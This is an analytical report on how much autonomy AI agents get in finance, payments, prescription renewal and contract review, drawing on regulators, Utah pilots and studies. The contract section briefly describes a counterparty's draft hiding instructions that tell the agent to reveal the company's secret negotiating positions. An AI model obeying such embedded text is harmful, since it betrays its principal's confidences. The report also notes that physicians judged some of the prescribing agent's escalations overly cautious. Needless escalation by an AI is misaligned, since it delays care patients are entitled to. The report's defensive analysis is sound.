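The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Its main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, with less autonomy and more direct human oversight for the most consequential uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists reversibility, financial impact and the scope of the agent's permissions among the factors a bank may weigh, and stresses that the framework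 creates no new requirements.

The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight's staff were watching but had no practical way to stop the orders in time, so by that definition they were not really on the loop.

Bank examiners are asking about AI even without binding rules. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

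The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is more cautious about agents. FINRA's earlier *GenAI* warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority and make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on December 7. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. The suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-change systems.

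A broker that followed the last suggestion exactly couldn't use the payment agent described above. That seems too strict for a $40 stationery bill but about right for customers' accounts, where the broker would be risking other people's savings. These practices are only suggestions, so a broker can depart from them, but it should expect to explain why. The market access rule is binding, and it still applies when a broker has an AI agent place its orders.

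The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Controls, including human oversight, would depend on the rating. The proposal lets each institution set the threshold at which an agent must ask for human approval.

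The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said that it doesn't plan separate rules for AI. It applies its existing rules, mainly a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their part of the business. A British bank therefore has no official monetary threshold to copy, and one of those managers may have to defend the threshold it chooses.

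### Shopping agents and spending mandates

When a customer's agent shops for them, the shop and the bank need to know what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with a group of payment companies, records this in "mandates", digital documents the customer signs with a cryptographic key. If the customer is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If not, they sign instructions in advance, such as "running shoes, size 9, up to $120, before Friday", and the agent shops within them. The signature makes any later change to the terms detectable. A further mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

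Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in April 2025. These replace the card number with a token, a stand-in number tied to one agent. The customer can set limits on the token, and the network can decline a payment that exceeds them. This makes the token closer to a hard limit than a mandate, which prevents overspending only if somebody in the chain checks the purchase against it before the money moves.

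Suppose the agent buys shoes for $180 under the $120 mandate. The record shows that the agent exceeded its authority, which gives the customer a strong case for a refund. If the agent buys an ugly pair for $110, it has stayed within the mandate, and the customer can rely only on the shop's returns policy. A vague mandate moves risk to the customer, because "Buy me some shoes" would have covered both purchases.

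The record doesn't settle who pays for the $180 pair. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50. But this protection doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave a card or access code, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Legislators had relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear whether the exception also covers a software agent. If it does, the customer could bear the loss even though the agent disobeyed. In Britain, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, so a signed limit of $120 should help the customer more there.

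If the bank refunds the customer, it may try to recover the money from the shop under the card network's rules, and the shop may blame the agent's provider. The provider is usually best placed to prevent the error, but its terms of service may disclaim liability. Until law or contracts settle who is liable, customers are safer with a low limit on the token itself, so that the network declines larger payments before there is a loss to dispute.

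## What may an agent do alone in patient advice and prescribing?

On its own, an agent may give general health information and tell someone to seek emergency care. It should not decide on its own to change a patient's treatment or to reassure a patient who has a warning sign. The main dispute is over whether an agent may also renew prescriptions for low-risk drugs. Utah has been testing this since January 2026, but about seven months later doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

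Thresholds are harder to set here than in finance because an agent often knows a symptom only from the patient's description. Delay can also harm patients, so sending every case to a doctor isn't necessarily safe.

### Five kinds of task

The rules in this table are suggestions for a clinic, and the last two columns matter most.

| Task | Example | What the agent may do alone | What a clinician must do |
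|---|---|---|---|
| General information | "What is this drug for?" | Answer from approved sources | Take over when the question concerns the patient's own symptoms |
| Judging urgency | Chest pain since this morning | Send the patient to emergency care | Confirm any advice to stay at home when there is a warning sign |
| Renewing a prescription | Another 90 days of a blood-pressure drug | Renew drugs on a tested list if every answer is routine | Handle all other drugs and any new symptom |
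| Changing care | Doubling a dose, or stopping a drug | Draft a proposal | Decide |
| Starting a drug | A cream for mild acne | Choose from a short fixed list, once tests support it | Decide everything else |

The agent can also put a request in the wrong row. "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" sounds like a request for general information, but ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who takes a blood thinner. A renewal that looks routine can also change a patient's care. If a specialist lowered the dose last month, renewing the old prescription raises it again. The clinic should therefore classify a request by what the patient might do after the answer. The agent also needs the patient's drug list before it answers even simple questions about medicines.

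### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Suppose 10,000 people describe chest pain to an agent, and 100 of them are having an emergency. The clinic can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Emergencies sent to hospital | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 80% |
| More cautious | 99 | 1 | 3,960 | 60% |

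The more cautious setting catches four more emergencies but leads to 1,980 more needless visits, or 495 for each extra emergency caught. It is the better choice if missing an emergency is more than 495 times as bad as a needless visit, which is plausible for a heart attack. A clinic should never set this threshold from a single accuracy figure, because the more cautious setting can be the better choice even though its overall accuracy is 20 percentage points lower.

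Under the cost rule, the agent should refer the patient whenever the chance of an emergency is above F/(F + M), where M is the loss from a missed emergency and F is the loss from a needless referral. If M is 495 times F, the cut-off is 1/496, or about 0.2%. For a question about a mild rash, where a wrong "wait and see" is perhaps ten times as bad as a wasted appointment, the cut-off is about 9%.

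A nurse's phone call is often a cheaper middle option. A nurse could call the 1,984 people for whom the two settings give different results, instead of the agent sending them all to hospital. But the agent shouldn't wait for anyone's approval before telling a patient with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, because acting at once is the cautious choice, as it is with a short freeze on a suspicious payment.

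### Trials of AI triage and advice

Tests on written cases show that general chatbots can miss many emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of its answers to emergency cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it tended to recommend less urgent care when relatives in the description played down the symptoms.

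The 52% result shows that a clinic should test unusual emergencies separately from well-known ones. It is not an estimate of how often real patients come to harm, because the 960 answers come from only 60 cases, a fraction of which were emergencies, and the researchers designed the test to expose weaknesses.

Real users add another source of error. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Three language models tested on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. For people using the same models, the figures were under 34.5% and under 44.2%. These participants did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked.

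The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% can't come from a lack of medical knowledge in the models. Some participants left out important details, and some didn't follow correct advice. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a clinic still has to test the agent with patients and measure what the patients decide to do.

### Utah's renewal pilot

Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than triage, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic,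 LLC*.

The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement limits the agent to 192 listed drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

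To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks that the names match and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. The agent then asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

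A case goes to a physician automatically if it is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, the drug may be causing complications, or the patient's information conflicts, for example because Surescripts shows a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one. However, the agreement doesn't state the thresholds, so an outside auditor couldn't use it to check whether the agent escalated a complex case when it should have.

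The agreement also has a weak default for technical failures. If the software can't match the patient to the prescription, the patient gets an email address for technical support, even though someone with two days of blood thinner left needs a clinician.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, and both Doctronic founders are among the authors. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The study is useful evidence about ordinary visits, but it doesn't directly test whether the agent notices that a drug the patient has taken for a long time has become unsafe.

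### When does the review become lighter?

The signed agreement sets three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This table gives prior review for 250 patients in total, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that it covered the first 250 renewals in each medication category. An amendment explains the difference. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

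The amendment is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have let the agent renew blood thinners on its own, even if nobody had tested it on them. If the new groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, phase one will require at least 2,250 prescriptions. Even 250 error-free cases in a group only show that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%.

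Press reports also differ from the agreement on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, and Fortune also gave 10% for the period after the first 250. The agreement requires review of every case, and the office's published list of changes doesn't include a cut to 10%, so the signed agreement is the better guide. The difference matters because if a tenth as many cases are reviewed and no errors are found, the upper limit that can be put on the error rate is ten times as high.

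The agreement sets no numerical pass mark for any phase. Its benchmarks are things to measure, such as how often the agent approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. The office can still refuse to let Doctronic's pilot advance. Since this first agreement, the office has said that companies ordinarily have to reach a numerical agreement rate before review becomes lighter.

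### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. After a second physician reviewed that 9%, at least one of the two physicians had supported 97% of the agent's renewal recommendations.

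The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
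| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is a weaker measure than the 91% figure, because the second physician saw only the disputed cases. If two physicians each approved a random 91% of requests without reading them, about 99% of requests would get at least one approval.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the requests, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small without giving its size. If there were 200 requests, for example, the true rate of agreement with the agent's renewals could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%. The state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but agreement doesn't prove safety, because a reviewer who sees only what the agent collected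 may miss the same facts the agent missed.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Since a physician had approved every renewal, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the agent would do alone.

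Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious escalations by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients who faced a needless delay, but the May results would not apply to the new version. The company should test the new setting on fresh cases and count how many appropriate escalations the system no longer makes.

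### The medical board's demand to stop

In a letter of April 20, 2026, most members of Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the board had heard about the agreement only after the system was live.

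The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also complained that the letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, should have come out of a public meeting.

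The reply is convincing about phase one but doesn't answer the board's main concern, which was that an agent would renew drugs without a physician's reassessment. Phases two and three would allow this, and physician review in phase one can't show that removing it later is safe. The promise to stop if benchmarks were missed was also weak, because the agreement gave no figures for them.

The board did get several changes, including a working group that now meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who also belongs to the state's healthcare AI advisory group, was more favourable in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), crediting the pilot with meaningful safeguards.

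### What the agent doesn't know about the patient

The dispute also led the state to examine what information a renewal needs. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record can also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026), the AI office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in long-term care, where Doctronic's agent works.

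The office still decided against requiring a full record. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also pointed out that existing care often falls short of this standard. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may give emergency refills without a prescriber's authorisation.

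This is a reasonable argument about access, but one of its supporting claims is doubtful. The memo says that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add little. Yet the same memo proposes laboratory checks for four drugs that remained on the list. Its proposed rules for higher-risk drugs are much closer to usable action thresholds than anything in the original agreement:

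| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain bleed, new interacting drugs and planned procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. Renew for 30 days at first, with current laboratory results on file. Require a physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year. |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course alone. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that. |
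| Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. |

Software can check most of these conditions without relying on the agent's judgement. It can apply hard limits that block a renewal based on a date, a missing test result or a "yes" to a screening question. The patient's answers are the weak point, because someone who doesn't recognise a sign of internal bleeding will answer "no".

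### From renewals to first prescriptions

Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further, because the agent also diagnoses the condition and chooses a new drug. There is little evidence on AI starting treatments. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of bone-marrow transplants. Physicians could still veto the prescription.

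Nolla reduces the potential harm by restricting what its app can do. The app uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from approved treatment plans. It may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, but no oral drugs. The office's rules require it to block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment. Its worst likely errors are therefore less harmful than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, even though starting a drug sounds riskier than renewing one.

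ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages, which this table compares with Doctronic's:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 drugs | Diagnosing acne and prescribing creams or gels |
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
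| Later review | 5–10% of renewals monthly | A weekly sample |
| Numerical pass mark | None in the agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Last reported phase | Phase one, about seven months after launch | Stage one, at launch in September 2026 |

The pass mark comes from the office's FAQ, which differs from ASCO AI in Oncology on several details. The FAQ describes approval by two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly review in the second and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third. It also calls for evidence from "hundreds of cases", more than the 100 patients in Nolla's first stage. Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and the FAQ does not include a decision on an extension.

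A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the app from prescribing. A hundred patients are too few to test a rule of "no missed hard stops" well. If only ten of them have such a condition and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla can test simple stops with invented patients, since software should always reject an age of 17, but it needs many real photographs to test whether the app recognises severe acne.

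Whether an agent meets the 95% mark also depends on whose agreement counts. Doctronic's results would have fallen short if only the first physician's judgement counted (91%), but passed if agreement from either physician was enough (97%). Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases. The state should decide how to measure agreement before the first stage ends.

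Two more Utah pilots cover renewals. Legion Health's pilot is limited to non-controlled psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. August AI's covers routine refills and had not begun as of early October.

### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers about agents that prescribe without a clinician approving each decision. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, so the figures may not represent prescribers nationally.

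About 67% of the prescribers would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent used a calibrated score to pass low-confidence cases to a clinician. On a five-point scale of safety compared with an agent that never escalates, they gave 3.7 to an agent with calibrated escalation and 2.1 to one with uncalibrated escalation. They apparently thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none. That may be too harsh, since a poorly calibrated score can still pick out the riskiest cases, but a clinic might well relax other checks because it trusts the score.

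Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold. About 60% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. Utah's arrangement is a compromise in which the company proposes benchmarks and the state must approve them.

### When the model is ignorant and when medicine is divided

An agent can be unsure for two reasons. It may have too little data on patients like the current one, perhaps because the patient has a rare kidney disease. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Or two established treatments may suit the patient about equally well, so that good doctors would disagree about which to choose. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even with data on a million similar patients.

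LaRocco and colleagues propose showing the clinician competing options when medical opinion is divided, but only the patient's information when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and its recommendation has no tested basis.

The survey supports the first half of this proposal more strongly than the second. It found that 71% of prescribers wanted to see competing options when medical opinion was divided. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge, 47% wanted no recommendation, but 37% still wanted to see the options.

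A single confidence score can't distinguish the two, because a score of 60% may reflect either. Statistical methods can separate them, but some require access to the model that a clinic renting it may not have. The clinic can at least compare each new patient with its past cases. If it finds very few similar ones, it should assume the agent lacks knowledge of such cases, whatever the score.

The difference also affects how the threshold should change over time. After collecting and testing enough cases, a clinic may let the agent handle a type of patient that was once unfamiliar. But more testing won't settle a choice between two equally good treatments that depends on what the patient values, so the patient and a clinician should still make that choice.

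### Who is liable for a wrong prescription?

LaRocco and colleagues also asked prescribers who should be responsible when an AI agent issues a new prescription and the patient has a serious reaction. In all four versions of the case, prescribers gave more responsibility to organisations (the developer, the health system and the regulator) than to the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. Prescribers gave the patient the least responsibility, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI.

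These answers suggest the sensible principle that responsibility for an error should fall on whoever could have prevented it. A clinician who saw a warning and had time to think could have stopped the prescription, unlike one whose name was merely on it. But the prescribers were judging their own profession's liability, and some said they would refuse to use AI if they could be blamed for its mistakes.

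In Utah, every AI prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name. Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the office's statement in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". The waiver doesn't stop a patient from suing, and companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

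Under Doctronic's terms of service, the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's slides for the medical board list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

Courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility as a doctor, as Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Until they do, a clinic should settle by contract who pays for which errors, and should not ask physicians to sign for decisions they have no chance to review.

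### The FDA and H.R. 238

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

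An agent that renews prescriptions on its own doesn't appear to fit this exemption, because no professional makes the decision. Doctronic has a better argument in phase one, when a physician reviews every renewal, but the argument weakens once the review comes after the renewal. Nolla's use of photographs is another reason to consider its app a device. According to LaRocco and colleagues, FDA guidance from January 2026 subjects autonomous agents to the agency's regulation, and the FDA has not cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service.

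The FDA has nevertheless signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A decision not to intervene is weaker protection than clearance, because the FDA can reverse that decision. A clinic in another state shouldn't assume it would get the same treatment.

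A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if a state law authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Even if the bill passed, Doctronic would need the FDA's authorisation to qualify, and a clinic would still have to decide which drugs its agent may prescribe alone.

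## What may an agent do alone in contract review?

An agent may extract terms from a contract, flag clauses that depart from company policy and draft edits on its own, because people can still correct its mistakes. In low-risk agreements, it may also mark the other side's wording as acceptable if the company has tested it on that type of clause. People should approve anything sent to the other side and sign the contract.

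### When does an error become binding?

| Action | What an error does | Can the company undo it? | May the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting terms | Puts a wrong date or sum in a summary | Yes, until someone relies on it | Yes, with sample checks |
| Flagging departures from policy | Hides a bad clause from the reviewer | Yes, until the contract binds | Yes, but a person always reads the most important clauses |
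| Proposing edits | Produces a poor draft | Yes, while the draft stays inside the company | Yes |
| Accepting the other side's wording | Gives something away | Easily before the draft goes out, awkwardly afterwards | Only for tested clause types |
| Sending a draft | Reveals information, or makes an offer the other side can accept | Often not | No |
| Signing | Binds the company | Only if the other side or a court agrees | No |

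A contract usually forms when one side accepts the other's offer. Many contracts, including most confidentiality agreements, don't need a signature, so an email saying "we accept your terms" can bind a company. The company can guard against this by stating on every draft and message that nothing binds it until a named officer signs. Its email system should add the statement automatically, so the agent can't leave it out.

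Extracting terms can lead to losses even if the agent only fills in a spreadsheet. Suppose the agent records the last day for cancelling a $60,000 subscription as June 30 when the contract gives May 31. The company may miss the deadline and owe another year's fee. A second person or program should check any date that triggers a payment or a renewal.

### Playbooks as thresholds

Legal departments already write down much of what an agent needs. A negotiation playbook lists the company's preferred, fallback and unacceptable positions, clause by clause, so that junior staff can negotiate routine contracts. Here is an invented one for a software company's confidentiality agreements:

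| Clause | Preferred | Fallback | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep secrets | Both companies | None | Only us |
| Duration | Three years | Up to five years | Longer, or no end date |
| Governing law | Our home state | Another US state | A foreign country |
| Ban on hiring each other's staff | None | 12 months, for staff on the project | Anything wider |
| Liability | No special clause | A promise to cover losses up to $100,000 | A promise to cover losses without a cap |
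| Disclosures that a court orders | Allowed | Allowed after notice to the other side | Not allowed |

To turn the playbook into action thresholds, the company decides what the agent does at each position. It accepts preferred wording. It replaces unacceptable wording with the preferred version. It sends a lawyer any clause that the playbook doesn't cover. Whether it may accept a fallback depends on what is at stake and who is on the other side:

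| Other side | Routine information | Source code, customer data or unreleased products |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Accept preferred positions and up to two fallbacks | Accept preferred positions only |
| Competitor, or possible buyer of the company | Accept preferred positions only | Accept nothing; a lawyer handles the agreement |

The limit of two fallbacks, like the daily cap on payments, restricts the combined effect of actions that may each be harmless alone. An agent that accepted every fallback would agree to the worst contract the company was willing to sign.

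A confidentiality agreement has no price, so this table uses the sensitivity of the information instead. For a purchase, the company can use contract value, but a contract with a low price can still carry a large liability. A $5,000 subscription with an uncapped promise to cover the supplier's losses could cost more than a $500,000 contract with liability capped at the price. The rule should therefore also limit the most the company could owe.

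Software can enforce parts of this scheme as hard limits. It can look up the other side in the company's records, count the fallbacks and check whether a clause matches approved text word for word. Fallback wording varies too much for an exact match, so the agent has to judge it. The company needs to test that judgement separately for each type of clause.

The playbook is also secret, because an opponent who learns that the company will accept five years has no reason to offer three. The other side's draft could contain hidden instructions for the agent to reveal its fallback positions, or the agent could mention them in a comment and fail to delete it. This is another reason for a person to read each message before it is sent.

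### One agreement, clause by clause

Suppose a cloud-storage supplier sends its own confidentiality agreement. The supplier is an ordinary company and will see only routine information, so the agent may accept up to two fallbacks.

| Clause | The supplier's draft | Position | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep secrets | Both companies | Preferred | Accepts |
| Duration | Five years | First fallback | Accepts |
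| Governing law | Another US state | Second fallback | Accepts |
| Hiring ban | 24 months, all staff | Unacceptable | Deletes it |
| Liability | A promise to cover all losses from a leak, at the end of a long definition | Unacceptable | Deletes it and alerts a lawyer |
| Court orders | No exception | Unacceptable | Adds the standard exception |
| Remembered information | Each side may use whatever its staff remember | Not in the playbook | Escalates |

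The lawyer agrees with deleting the liability promise and also strikes out the clause on remembered information, which would let the supplier use much of what it learns. A contracts manager reads the marked-up draft and sends it.

The supplier accepts everything except the deletion of the hiring ban, and offers a 12-month ban for staff on the project instead. The playbook allows that, but it would be the third fallback, so the agent escalates it and the lawyer accepts. Before an officer signs, software compares the final file with the agreed draft, word by word, in case someone has changed the text since.

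The lawyer has made three decisions without reading the whole agreement. If the agent had missed the promise buried in the definition, the lawyer would probably never have seen it.

### Missed clauses and false alarms

A missed clause can cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose a lawyer takes a few minutes, worth $25, to dismiss a false alarm. A missed promise to cover losses has a 2% chance of leading to a $50,000 claim, so it costs $1,000 on average, as much as 40 false alarms. By the cost rule, the agent should flag a clause whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 2.4%, unless that produces so many flags that the lawyer stops reading them.

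Missed clauses are also harder to detect than false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agreements contain an uncapped promise, and the agent flags 118 agreements, 18 correctly and 100 wrongly. The lawyer sees all 100 false alarms and will complain about them. The two misses are among the 882 agreements the agent didn't flag. Nobody reads those, and even if the lawyer checked a random 50 of them, the chance of finding at least one miss would be only 11%. A team that responds only to complaints will make the agent flag fewer and fewer agreements, and won't notice the extra misses.

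A better way to measure the agent's miss rate is to plant bad clauses, as in tests of human reviewers. If the company inserts 200 of them into copies of old agreements, some in the wrong section or in unusual words, and the agent misses 20, its true miss rate on clauses like these is probably between 6% and 15%. The test should also include agreements with a necessary clause removed, because a missing clause leaves no suspicious text for the agent to notice.

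### Forty clauses at 99%

An agent that judges 99% of clauses correctly will still make errors in many contracts. If a contract has 40 clauses and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Over 500 such contracts, a company should expect about 200 wrong judgements, spread over roughly 165 contracts.

The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, depending on how often errors fall in the same contract, such as a badly scanned one. The company therefore has to measure accuracy per contract as well as per clause.

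To cut the 33% to 5%, the agent would have to be right on 99.87% of clauses. To show that accuracy with 95% confidence, it would have to review about 2,300 clauses in a row without an error.

It is easier to reduce the number of clauses that matter. If only five of the 40 could do serious harm, the chance of an error in those five is about 5%. If a lawyer then reads them and catches 80% of errors, the chance falls to about 1%. This works only if the agent finds all the text that belongs to those clauses, including a liability promise at the end of a definition.

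### How well does AI review contracts?

Early systems raised far too many false alarms. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 41 kinds of clause. When the best model was set to find 80% of the marked passages, fewer than half of its flags were right. *Better Call GPT* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) later compared language models with junior lawyers on procurement contracts, using senior lawyers' judgement as the standard. The best models found issues about as accurately as the junior lawyers did, in minutes instead of about an hour.

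The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, compared four commercial tools with lawyers on questions supplied by law firms. The lawyers were "average" independent practitioners who had two weeks to answer and didn't know they were part of a benchmark. A language model graded the answers against a list of required points.

| Task | Questions | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
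| Extracting terms | 30 | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising a document | 20 | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Redlining (amending clauses and reviewing marked changes) | 20 | 79.7% | 59.4% or 65.0% |

The lead in extraction is small enough to be chance, but the lawyers were clearly ahead on redlining. Vals AI gives the best tool's redlining score as 65.0% in a table and 59.4% in the text. The 59.4% figure is more likely to be right, because it equals 41 of the 69 points graded, while no whole number of points gives 65.0%.

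Some features of the test favoured the tools. Vendors could withdraw from a task before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the report. The lawyers also lost marks for short answers, such as correctly saying that a party could end a contract for breach but leaving out the time allowed to fix the breach first. But the redlining test used the tools' general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features.

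These tools ran on models that are now about two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The types of error are more useful, because a deployer can test for each of them:

- The tools often stopped after one relevant clause. When a contract contained three disclaimers of warranty, every tool found at least one and none found all three.
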